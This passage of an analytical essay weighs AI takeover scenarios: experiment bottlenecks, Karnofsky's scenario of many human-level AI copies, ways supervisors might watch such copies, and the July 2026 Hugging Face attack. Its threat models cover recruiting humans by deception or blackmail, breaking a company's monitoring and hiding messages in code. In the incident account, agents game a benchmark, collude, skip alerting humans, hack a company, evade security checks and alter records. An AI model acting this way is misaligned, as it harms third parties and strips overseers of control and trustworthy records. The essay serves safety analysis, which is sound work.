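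They also spend most of the three days waiting. The conversation takes about thirty minutes of alien time and the exploration of the network another five. A century of work on proteins takes a twentieth of a second. Nearly all of the remaining seventy-one hours must be spent on things that happen at the aliens' pace, such as downloads, laboratory work and mail.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this problem. Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframes, argued in 1967 that the part of a job which cannot be accelerated soon limits the whole. If a fraction p of the original time becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

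1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a plan requires 30 days of thinking and 60 days of waiting for six experiments, each of which lasts ten days and depends on the one before. At fifty times human speed, about what the fastest commercial models reach, the thinking takes 0.6 days and the whole plan takes 60.6 days instead of 90, which is only 1.49 times as fast. At a million times human speed, the thinking takes less than three seconds, but the plan still takes 60 days. If all 90 days were digital work that sped up equally, the plan would take 1.8 days at fifty times human speed.

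Gwern Branwen's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* examines the same limit. In the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, two people who enter the chamber live through a year while one day passes outside. Branwen finds few uses for it. Nobody inside can send an email, order a part or ask a colleague outside whether an idea is crazy. A drug company inside cannot run a trial on patients outside. Google could put its Android programmers in the chamber for a year to fix bugs, but it would still have to test their work outside afterwards. The chamber helps most when whoever is first takes all the gains, as when a hedge fund wants a year of research before the market opens tomorrow.

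Branwen then argues that people who dismiss fast AI are picturing it inside the chamber. A fast AI would have an internet connection, even if it seemed slow. It could work on another task while it waited, it would not age, and it could slow itself down when it had nothing to do. These are good replies to the claim that speed is useless, but the AI would still have to wait the 60 days. It would have the equivalent of eight years in that time to think about what to do next.

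How the AI uses those years could matter more than its speed. If better planning makes two of the six experiments unnecessary, the plan takes 20 fewer days, whereas going from fifty times human speed to a million times saves about 14 hours.

### Side by side or one after another

More laboratories can also shorten the wait. If the six experiments test separate recipes, the AI can run them all at once and finish in 10.6 days. If they form three pairs, and each pair depends on the previous one, the wait is 30 days.

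A strict sequence of experiments is harder to shorten, but an AI with enough equipment could sometimes run every experiment it might need at once. Suppose the sequence has six steps, and each experiment has two possible results that call for different next experiments. The AI could start 63 experiments together, with one for the first step, two for the second, four for the third and so on. After ten days it would pick out the results that applied. With ten possible results at each step, it would need 111,111 experiments, which few laboratories would agree to run.

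Running the experiments in parallel works only if the later ones need nothing but information from the earlier ones. If the third experiment uses cells that grew in the second, it can't start early, however many laboratories there are. Extra copies of the AI don't help either, because the experiments are limited by cells, instruments and bench space.

### Luuk's simulated researchers

Hendrik Luuk, of the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, tried to measure how far intelligence can shorten this kind of search. Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated researcher who faces 100 hypotheses. Adopting one raises or lowers a score, depending on which others the researcher has already adopted. Some become testable only after the researcher has confirmed others. In most scenarios, the researcher also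 faces many hypotheses that never change the score.

The researcher tests one hypothesis at a time. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. β represents intelligence in the model, and Luuk sets it at 0.1 for a regular researcher, 0.9 for a superintelligent one and 1 for a perfect one. Each test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones, regardless of the researcher's intelligence. In two scenarios, the researcher must also wait for authorisation for ten of the hypotheses, called gates.

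Luuk ran each scenario 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence. For three of those levels, the table gives the average time the researcher took to make every gain it could.

| Scenario | Known at the start | Useless hypotheses per real one | Regular | Superintelligent | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
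| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Digital with gates | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
| Physical with gates | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

A perfect chooser therefore needs 902 units in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk concludes that experiments set a minimum on the time any intelligence needs.

He also derives a limit on what better choices can gain. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses is productive, the chance that the next pick is a good one is

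π(β) = β + (1 − β)·r

The advantage of one researcher over another is the ratio of their values of π. If 5% of the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent researcher succeeds on 90.5% of picks and the regular one on 14.5%, a ratio of 6.2. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the ratio rises toward a limit of 0.9/0.1, or nine. In the simulations it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who predicts a fast takeover. Intelligence gives a large advantage only if most hypotheses are useless. But adding useless hypotheses to his first scenario slowed the regular researcher from 22 units to 98 without making the superintelligent one any faster. A superintelligence could therefore have a large advantage over people and still make slow progress in absolute terms.

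### What the model assumes

The general point is sound, but the figures mostly restate the assumptions. At 100 units per physical test, 902 units is about nine tests, which is also about how many the perfect chooser needs in the digital setting. The hundredfold gap between the two settings therefore comes from the length Luuk assumed for a physical test. The limit of nine also follows from his choice of 0.1 as the regular researcher's β. Against his weakest researcher, whose β is 0.0009, the limit is a thousand. Nobody has measured β for a human scientist, so we can't use the model to estimate how much a superintelligence would gain over one.

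Luuk calls the fixed time per test his model's strongest commitment. A better mind might invent a quicker method, but he replies that the new method would itself need testing. He is right, but the AI would need to do this testing only once and would save time on every later experiment, as he acknowledges. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) describes an agent built to save time on experiments. It predicts the result of an expensive measurement from a cheap one, and makes the expensive measurement when the prediction is too uncertain.

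His researcher also learns only one thing from each test. Luuk argues that richer experiments would make little difference, since a perfect chooser already wastes almost no tests. But if a single experiment could confirm three independent hypotheses, the perfect chooser could go below the floor of 902 units, perhaps to about 300. The model also contains all its hypotheses from the start, so even the best mind can't think of one that the programmer left out. Mathematicians and chemists would probably say that their best colleagues are valuable because they think of hypotheses that others miss.

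The model overstates the machine's advantage by assuming that it chooses perfectly. A perfect chooser would know which hypothesis is best before testing it, so it would hardly need a laboratory. Real gains have been smaller so far. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Aspuru-Guzik (2026) replayed archived chemical measurements to an AI agent that could choose which sample to measure next. The agent reached the best reaction condition at about its seventh measurement, while a random order took 14.5 on average. This roughly halved the number of measurements but didn't change how long each one takes.

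### Six rounds in a real laboratory

A computer can check a candidate answer in mathematics at almost no cost, but Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks completed by early 2026 gives some idea of the delays.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, to a robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein without living cells by finding a better mixture of cell extract, DNA, salts and other ingredients. The model designed plates of mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next round. After six rounds in six months, the cost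 had fallen to $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe.

Most reactions took 20 hours. The six rounds tested 29,527 different mixtures, which would have taken 67 years one at a time, so it was essential to run them in parallel. But each round depended on the results of the last, so at least six reactions had to run one after another. Those six took up only five days of the six months.

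The other days went on practical work. Ginkgo's staff prepared and loaded chemicals, changed stock solutions that the robots dispensed badly, and improved the cell extract and the DNA. Some reactions sat for up to 30 hours because the laboratory was busy. GPT-5 also proposed enzymes that were not for sale. The last three rounds took two months, or about twenty days each. If the model spent a full day of each round thinking, which seems generous, an infinitely fast model would have shortened the round by 5%, much less than more robots and better stockrooms could have.

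It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model's intelligence. Its designs became much better in the fourth round, when it gained internet access, data-analysis software and the paper with the best existing recipe, and when the better cell extract and DNA arrived. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that people had to oversee protocol changes and handle the chemicals.

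Trials of Google's laboratory agent show why an AI can't rely on its own reasoning and skip the tests. According to 张's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agent identified what appeared to be a better molecule in a screen involving myoglobin, a muscle protein. A control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes another trial, in which the agent detected an unexpected measurement and offered a hypothesis, but a human operator found the cause.

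### Whose time is it?

A fast AI has more time to prepare its next move when its opponents are slow, but it has to wait like anyone else when it needs the result of a slow process. The following table converts some waits into thinking time for an AI running at fifty times human speed. The 20-hour incubation comes from the Ginkgo project, and the other durations are rough examples.

| Event | Time outside | Thinking time for the AI | Effect on its plan |
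|---|---|---|---|
| A negotiator pauses | 10 seconds | 8 minutes | Helps |
| A security team responds to an alarm | 4 hours | 8 days | Helps |
| Ministers arrange an emergency meeting | 1 day | 7 weeks | Helps |
| A protein reaction incubates | 20 hours | 6 weeks | Delays |
| A ship carries equipment across the Pacific | 3 weeks | 3 years | Delays |
| Builders complete a factory | 2 years | 100 years | Delays |

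Breaking into computers is the clearest case in which speed is an advantage. The intruder can try an attack, read the error message and try again in seconds, before the defenders have organized a response. Luuk accepts this as the main exception to his argument. Even here, the intruder can't control the pace if an account locks after five wrong passwords or a machine needs a physical key.

Markets reward speed too, but trading programs already react in far less than a second, so a fast AI would gain more from doing a month's research overnight than from placing its orders sooner. In a live negotiation, it could prepare an answer to everything the other side might say and work out what each hesitation meant, but it would still have to wait if a cautious person wanted a night to think before signing.

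Work that depends on cells, factories and freight is among the hardest to speed up by thinking faster. Genewein and colleagues list the rates of chemical reactions and the time it takes to move heavy things among the limits on fast digital researchers. These limits apply to any plan that needs a pathogen, a robot army or its own power stations. They also apply to some AI research, since better chips need factories.

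Slow institutions can help or hinder a fast AI. A parliament that takes a year to pass a law gives the AI a year to act before the law exists, but if the AI needs a licence from that parliament, it loses the year. Luuk recommends gates of the second kind, such as approvals by several people, and says they slow a superintelligence disproportionately. In his digital scenario, they made the superintelligent researcher take 4.9 times as long and the regular one 1.6 times as long. But they added only 41 units to the superintelligent researcher's time, compared with 56 to the regular one's, and the superintelligent one still finished in about a third of the time. Gates are useful because they give people time to notice and refuse, so a gate where somebody approves every request after a fixed delay would offer little protection.

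For the same reason, a long wait is not always a serious obstacle to a takeover. An AI can wait three weeks for cargo to arrive by sea if nobody knows there is anything to look for, but the delay matters a great deal if the authorities are looking for the cargo.

### Ways to shorten the wait

The people in Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" avoid building a laboratory by calculating how proteins fold, reading other people's results and paying a stranger to mix the vials. An AI could use the same three methods. Together they form the main reply to the argument that slow experiments would hold back a fast-thinking AI, and they matter especially for scenarios in which an AI seizes power with a secret invention.

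Simulation replaces some experiments with computation, which a data centre can speed up. It works well where people already understand the physics or have plenty of measurements. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over decades. Genewein and colleagues doubt that simulation can replace experiments on new organisms, which are too complex to simulate precisely for long. But they expect more capable AI to need fewer experiments, because it would start with better hypotheses.

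Existing data can make new discoveries unnecessary. Luuk concedes that if published knowledge already suffices for a catastrophe, his argument about experiments no longer applies, and safety depends on what the AI is permitted and equipped to do. He thinks reasoning alone seldom suffices, and cites the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. The example is stronger evidence that reasoning alone seldom gives certainty than that it seldom gives useful results. An AI building a weapon needs it to work, but may not need a theory that physicists would accept.

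An AI could avoid spending years building a laboratory by hiring contractors. Companies already synthesise DNA and run tests for paying customers, and an AI could place orders with many of them at once. But outsourcing would not make cells grow faster, and every order would go through a person or a screening program, which could lead to questions about its purpose.

An AI could also skip the experiments and gamble. Suppose that each of the six ten-day experiments would have caught a fatal mistake one time in five. A plan that skips all six would be ready in 0.6 days and would work with a probability of 0.8⁶, or 26%. If better judgement cut the chance of a mistake at each step to one in twenty, the probability would rise to 74%. Extra speed would improve the odds only if the AI could use the additional thinking to find mistakes without experiments.

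## A population of human-level AIs: Holden Karnofsky's scenario

Slow experiments are less of an obstacle to a takeover that relies on a very large workforce than to one that relies on a single brilliant invention. Holden Karnofsky described the first kind in his 2022 essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", where he asks whether AIs about as capable as skilled people could win because there are so many of them. Other accounts usually gave the AI what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, such as the ability to manipulate almost anyone or to devise plans no human could imagine. Karnofsky thinks the danger does not depend on such powers.

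### The argument

The argument has six steps:

1. A company builds an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do. Karnofsky supposes that this happens around 2036.
2. Training the AI takes so much more computing than running it that the company can immediately run several hundred million copies.
3. The copies earn money and make the software more efficient, which pays for more copies, until there are billions.
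4. The copies want to overthrow humanity, and they cooperate to do it.
5. They find places to run where people cannot switch them off.
6. From there they build or seize enough military power to defeat everyone else.

For the fourth step, Karnofsky supposes without argument that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that join forces against them. He leaves the question of motive to other essays and aims only to show that such an attack could succeed.

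Several hundred million copies would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky compares them to a planet of highly skilled humans who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about these humans, even though they could not come to Earth.

He tells the story in two versions. In the first, companies install AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable. The AIs mostly behave until they have a real chance of winning, much as a population avoids isolated, doomed attacks before a revolution. In the second, people cautiously run only a few human-level AIs, which leaves a lot of computing power that could run more. One AI escapes, copies itself onto hacked servers and recruits a few people. It starts earning money to rent more hardware, and the operation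 might look from the outside like a small investment firm that spends heavily on computing.

### Counting the copies

Karnofsky's estimate of the population is a single division. If C is the number of operations used in training, f the operations per second that one copy needs, and Y the number of seconds in a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷), then the training computer could run

n = C / (f·Y)

copies for a year. He takes C as 10³⁰ and f as 10¹⁴, which gives about 320 million. Both figures are adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computing human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain.

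Real figures are now available for part of this calculation. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, though the largest may have taken more. The total includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

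The amount of computation needed to run a copy is still a guess. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, put GPT-5 at 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 300 billion operations per token and ten tokens a second, the human pace assumed for the data centre, f is 3 × 10¹² operations per second. The computation used in a training run of 10²⁶ operations could then run about 1.1 million copies for a year. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, guesses that some Claude models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. That would triple the computation needed per copy and reduce the number of copies to 350,000.

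The 2026 example's training run is ten thousand times smaller than Karnofsky's, but each copy takes only about 33 times less computing to run, so the population falls by a factor of 300. The number of copies depends mainly on how much data the model was trained on. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data, and running the model takes two for each token it produces. The computing used for training can therefore produce about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever the model's size. Karnofsky's figures imply about 33 quadrillion tokens of training data, compared with 110 trillion for the 2026 example. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* similarly predicts that larger models trained on more data will support more tokens per second.

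This makes the training run a poor measure of how many AIs there could be. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training, which lowers the estimate, but they do not reduce the number of chips. A company also has far more hardware than one training run requires. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At the rate Epoch assumed for OpenAI's chips, that many would perform 10²⁶ operations in four days.

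| Computing used | Operations per second for each copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run, 10³⁰ operations | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| A training run of 2026, 10²⁶ operations | 3 × 10¹² | 1.1 million |
| The same run, with Nesov's larger model | 9 × 10¹² | 350,000 |
| Anthropic's fleet of late 2025, running copies all year | 3 × 10¹² | 96 million |

The last row assumes that no chips are used for research or paying customers, so a realistic figure might be half as large. Chip fleets have also grown since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

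The number of copies could fall again if each has to keep a long history in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated what all the world's Blackwell chips could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model that is probably cheaper to run than the leading ones. With 8,000 tokens of history for each request, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second, enough for two billion human-paced copies. With 128,000 tokens, they could support only 50 million. Copies that had to remember a long plot would need the longer history. However, Epoch expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would make up for the reduction in about three years.

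The computer used for one training run in 2026 therefore could not run Karnofsky's several hundred million copies, although the world's chips together could. A single company's AIs could no longer reach such numbers just by taking over the computer that trained them. They would need most of the company's chips, or chips belonging to others.

### Taking away numbers, shared aims and speed

The scenario already does without superhuman quality, so the removal test has to look at its other advantages.

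A handful of human-level AIs would not threaten civilisation, just as a handful of clever criminals with an internet connection does not. Karnofsky's second version starts with a handful, so it works only if they multiply. On the data centre figures, a million human-paced copies need about 10,000 chips, which cost some $175 million a year to rent at two dollars an hour each. The same amount of thinking would cost about $16 billion if bought as output tokens at the list price of GPT-6 Astra. A gang of good hackers might earn the lower sum, but they would find it much harder to earn the higher one without a bank, a tax office or the company selling the tokens noticing.

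Shared aims are just as necessary. Suppose that each of a million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance each year of telling somebody about the plot. The chance that at least one would talk in a year is 63%. With 300 million copies, about 300 would be expected to talk each year. Without shared aims, many of the AIs would also be helping to defend against a takeover. A workforce of that size could still transform the economy, but its members would have no particular reason to seize power together.

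A reader of the essay asked why AIs built for different purposes would not have goals as varied as people's. Karnofsky replied to a similar question that he saw no clear answer, but thought AIs were reasonably likely to have common goals if developers used very similar processes to make them all. That seems plausible for copies of one model but much less certain for models from rival companies. Even slightly different goals might set AIs against each other, since each side would want to control what happened after a takeover.

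The scenario depends less on speed. The estimate is already based on copies that think at a human pace, and most of the plan consists of waiting, earning and recruiting, so slower copies would just need longer to prepare. Speed would matter once the copies were discovered, because people could then shut down the few sites that house most of the servers, and the copies would have to respond within hours. Numbers and speed also have to be removed together, because 20,000 copies at fifty times human pace do as much thinking as a million at human pace.

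### Helpers, robots and territory

Karnofsky proposes in an appendix that the AIs establish an "AI headquarters", a site under their control where they can run servers, do research and eventually make weapons. Making more copies does not give the AIs a body or a building, and several steps toward establishing the headquarters require something that a program cannot supply.

| Step | What copies could do online | What they would need from outside |
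|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Trade, write software, sell research | People or firms willing to deal with them |
| Finding a safe place to run | Break into servers, fake the records of their work | An owner or tenant for any site of their own |
| Making weapons | Design them and order parts | Factories, laboratories, robots or hired workers |
| Defending the site | Disable attackers' computers | Drones, soldiers or a friendly government |

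Human allies matter most, at least early on. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit them through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment afterwards. The allies could buy land and rent servers in their own names, so that the headquarters would officially be human property. Some allies might not know whom they were working for. An AI could also sign contracts digitally or pose as an ordinary customer of a cloud provider.

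The copies could delay the need for a headquarters by hiding inside their owner's data centre. They would break the company's monitoring and make it appear that they were all working on profitable projects. This would give them computing power and time, but no protection once somebody noticed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so there would be a lot of hardware elsewhere to rent or infiltrate.

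### Can anyone afford a population of thinkers?

Karnofsky wrote before companies began selling models that reason at length before they answer. If the first human-level AI works this way, it could cost far more to run than he assumed. On one set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting, and nobody could afford hundreds of millions of AI workers at that price. The technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* concludes more generally that if a model needs more computing for each answer, a developer can run fewer copies at once. A hundredfold increase would reduce the 1.1 million copies to 11,000.

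Measurements suggest a smaller correction for ordinary work. Epoch AI estimates that a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day of reading, writing and thinking, or 30,000 an hour. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that took people an hour, which is 3 to 33 times as many. After adjusting for this, Epoch estimated that the chips OpenAI had in 2025 could run seven million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that the AI can do at all. The range includes both the workforce of a large company and Karnofsky's entire population.

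Falling prices also mean that high costs would delay the scenario rather than rule it out. If the price of a fixed ability falls five- to thirteenfold a year, a hundredfold excess in cost disappears in two or three years. People would benefit from the delay if they used it to study a small number of expensive human-level AIs before the population became large.

### Copies with the same blind spots

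A million copies of one model lack the independent judgment of a million different experts. If the model misunderstands how a bank detects fraud, every copy will misunderstand it in the same way, so consulting other copies will not correct the mistake. Defenders could exploit this by testing a trap a thousand times on their own copy before using it against the others.

Developers can make copies more varied by giving them different training, instructions and experience, and an AI headquarters could presumably do the same. But the copies' similarity is the best reason to expect them to share aims and keep each other's secrets, so diversifying to avoid making the same mistakes would make it harder for a group of AIs to rely on every member's loyalty.

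### The fully automated firm

Human organisations become harder to run as they grow, so hundreds of millions of AIs conspiring together might spend most of their time coordinating. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the fullest reply to this objection in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about business rather than takeover that he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It describes a company whose workers and managers are all AIs.

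Such a company could copy its best engineer, or an entire team that already works well together, and assign the copies to a thousand projects instead of hiring and training people one at a time. Copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and review every piece of code and every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" would then absorb what the copies had learned. No employee would have private interests to pursue at the firm's expense.

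Patel connects this with Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because arranging everything through the market is costly. If cooperation inside a firm becomes cheaper, firms should grow. They might not grow into one giant company, because internal plans can become unrealistic without profits and losses to correct them. Patel gives the picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a similar workforce of emulated human brains, mostly copied from a small number of unusually productive people. Copies of the same person form clans whose members trust one another, and a worker can split off a short-lived copy to do a single task. But the clans compete for work, and Hanson does not expect them to unite against ordinary humans, many of whom live on their investments. So even if copies of one mind cooperate easily, artificial minds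 in general may not.

Patel's firm may be most worrying for Karnofsky's scenario because its AI executives know everything about the business, while its shareholders know no more than shareholders do today. AIs that wanted to divert part of the company's computing to a headquarters would have to deceive shareholders who can barely follow what the company is doing. Large numbers of agents can already cooperate on a harmful task, as about 1,200 did in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but running Google would be much harder.

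### From many workers to victory

Karnofsky is least specific about the final step. His AIs might build overwhelming numbers of military robots, disable most of the world's computers or release a biological weapon, but he does not work through any of these plans in detail. Large projects take time even with plenty of skilled workers, and carrying them out in secret would be harder still. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production.

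One reply is that only one of the AIs' plans has to work. If companies and armies have already put AIs in charge of drones, cars and factories, the copies could seize that equipment instead of making their own. They could also aim at first to deter attack rather than to conquer. Karnofsky points out that many small countries are safe from attack because they could do too much damage in return, and an AI headquarters might reach the same position while people were still arguing about its intentions.

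That would be a serious defeat for humanity, but the AIs would not yet have defeated everyone combined. A headquarters that others hesitate to attack still needs electricity, spare parts and new chips, most of which would come from places that people control. Karnofsky expects people to see some warning signs but thinks they may react too late, as governments often do before revolutions. A reader objected that revolutions divide a population, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so have reason to resist it. The reader admitted that humanity has an imperfect record of cooperating on global problems.

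The essay makes a good case that hundreds of millions of united human-level AIs would be a danger on the scale of a major war, but it gives much less reason to think they would win such a war. That would depend heavily on how much of the physical economy people had already handed over to them.

### Many ordinary minds or one great one

Such a population might be easier to control than one vastly superior mind, even if it is just as dangerous. The AI researcher Joar Skalse raised this possibility in "How Smart Are Humans?". Skalse suggests that humans may be only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps 50% more, and owe most of their success to language, which lets knowledge accumulate over generations. A species can acquire language only once, so if no comparable leap remains, AI might produce "geniuses, but not AI gods".

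One commenter drew almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that if people dominate other animals because they share knowledge, AIs should dominate people, since copying a mind transfers knowledge far better than teaching does. Skalse agreed that unchecked AIs would end up with most of the power on Earth, even if each was no cleverer than a human. But Skalse thought the source of their advantage would matter, because human supervisors have a better chance with minds they can understand.

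The commenter disagreed, arguing that a group collectively far smarter than any group of humans is simply a superintelligence with its parts in different places, and would be difficult to supervise or confine for the same reasons. Another participant added that a genius running ten thousand times faster, on ten thousand processors at once, would in effect already be a god.

Skalse conceded that a large group of copies that had interacted freely for a long time would be about as hard to understand as one great mind. But people could restrict how the copies interact. They could give each copy useful work without letting it talk to the others, and try to make each one trustworthy before allowing any contact. They could also set the rules under which the copies first meet, as a constitution does for a country, and limit the group's memory and processors. None of these measures works on a single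 mind whose individual thoughts are already beyond human understanding.

Skalse's argument is stronger for the period before the copies are free to cooperate, and the commenter's is stronger for the period after. How long the first period lasts depends on whether anyone keeps the copies separate, which costs money because copies that cannot communicate with each other are less useful.

Once the copies communicate, it still helps that people can understand each of them, although no one person could read everything they wrote. A million copies working at human pace produce about 860 billion tokens a day. If each reader covered 240,000 tokens a day, reading it all would take 3.6 million people, but reading a random sample of one message in a thousand would take only 3,600. If a plot required ten thousand openly incriminating messages, those readers would find about ten on average. If the messages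 came from a mind superior to ours, people could read every word and still not recognise the plot.

The copies might avoid detection by dividing the plot into innocent-looking pieces or by writing in code. They might also stop using words. Patel expects the AIs in an automated firm to exchange their internal representations directly, with almost no misunderstanding, and a human reader could not understand such messages. In a footnote, Patel considers that AIs might keep using tokens because having to express a thought briefly forces a mind to work out what matters. But the tokens would not have to belong to any human language.

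## 1,200 agents working together: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Skalse's proposal to keep copies of an AI apart works only if the barriers between them hold. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent could run commands on a computer. About 95% were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Since each agent's ability was roughly fixed, the incident gives some idea of what having many agents adds.

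The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It describes what three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI was slow to discover that the attackers were its own agents. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data, and made the discovery three days later.

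### How the group formed

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness does not lead to the flag. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a place where they could leave messages for one another.

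An agent that named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the main message board on the evening of 8 July by asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 per agent. Another board, opened five hours before this one, never came into wide use.

Within an hour, one agent suggested a way to produce the correct flag for any task, and within four hours another had confirmed that it worked. The agents could have passed by submitting their flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The group spent the next few days trying to satisfy or fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

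### Who assigned the work

About ten hours after the board opened, PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and far more computing left to use. The new agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work. It sent about a fifth of all assignments on 9 July, but only about a twentieth by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

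Dozens or hundreds of agents worked on each of the largest projects. Agents with identical tasks formed teams, and shared equipment had owners. An agent could post HOLD to make others wait or VETO to stop a plan, and the others usually complied. Once, the owner of a shared file disappeared. A teammate checked what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate for taking over.

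The rules did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. At least 19 agents adopted digital signatures after one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. But one of the others acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

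The group was better at correcting mistakes it could test. When agents' machines began to restart for no obvious reason, the group first suspected that they had run out of memory. Agents whose machines had plenty of memory soon reported restarts too, and the group dropped the theory. The belief about the scorer survived because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent learned its score. The agents were also copies of nearly the same model and had read the same paper, so they were likely to misread it in the same way.

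### Why agents gave up their own tasks

Some experiments could show the group how the scorer worked but might ruin the experimenter's own attempt. The main coordinator had recruiters look for agents with little computing left. Many agents also considered themselves "poisoned" and thought they had little to lose, because they had seen the flag too early and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One that still had a very large computing budget hesitated until others urged it on, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

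Not every agent agreed. The one that had proposed a series of these experiments withdrew from its own experiment at the last minute because it judged that what the others would learn didn't justify the risk to its score. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said agents tended to accept a loss if it helped the others a lot, but not if it helped only a little.

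Training probably explains some of this cooperation. OpenAI had trained its agents to work together through an approved channel, and the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that the agents might also have had shared rewards. Karnofsky's scenario assumes that copies would cooperate against people's wishes, and OpenAI's agents did so without anyone telling them to.

The investigators found no agent that alerted a person, though they found between three and six that considered it. If copies decided independently, zero informers among 1,200 would be compatible with a rate of one in 400, and at that rate a plot involving a million copies would have about 2,500 informers. But copies of one model with similar instructions tend to make the same choice, so a larger group might also have had none. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not part of their task or that there was no user to tell,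 although by then they had internet access and could have sent an email.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because it hosted records of earlier test runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent called 38148c found working login details for the site, and early the next morning it found a way to read files on one of the company's servers. Within hours, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board had joined in. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers.

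By the following morning, the agents had reached much of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They also evaded some security checks and altered parts of the records of their actions.

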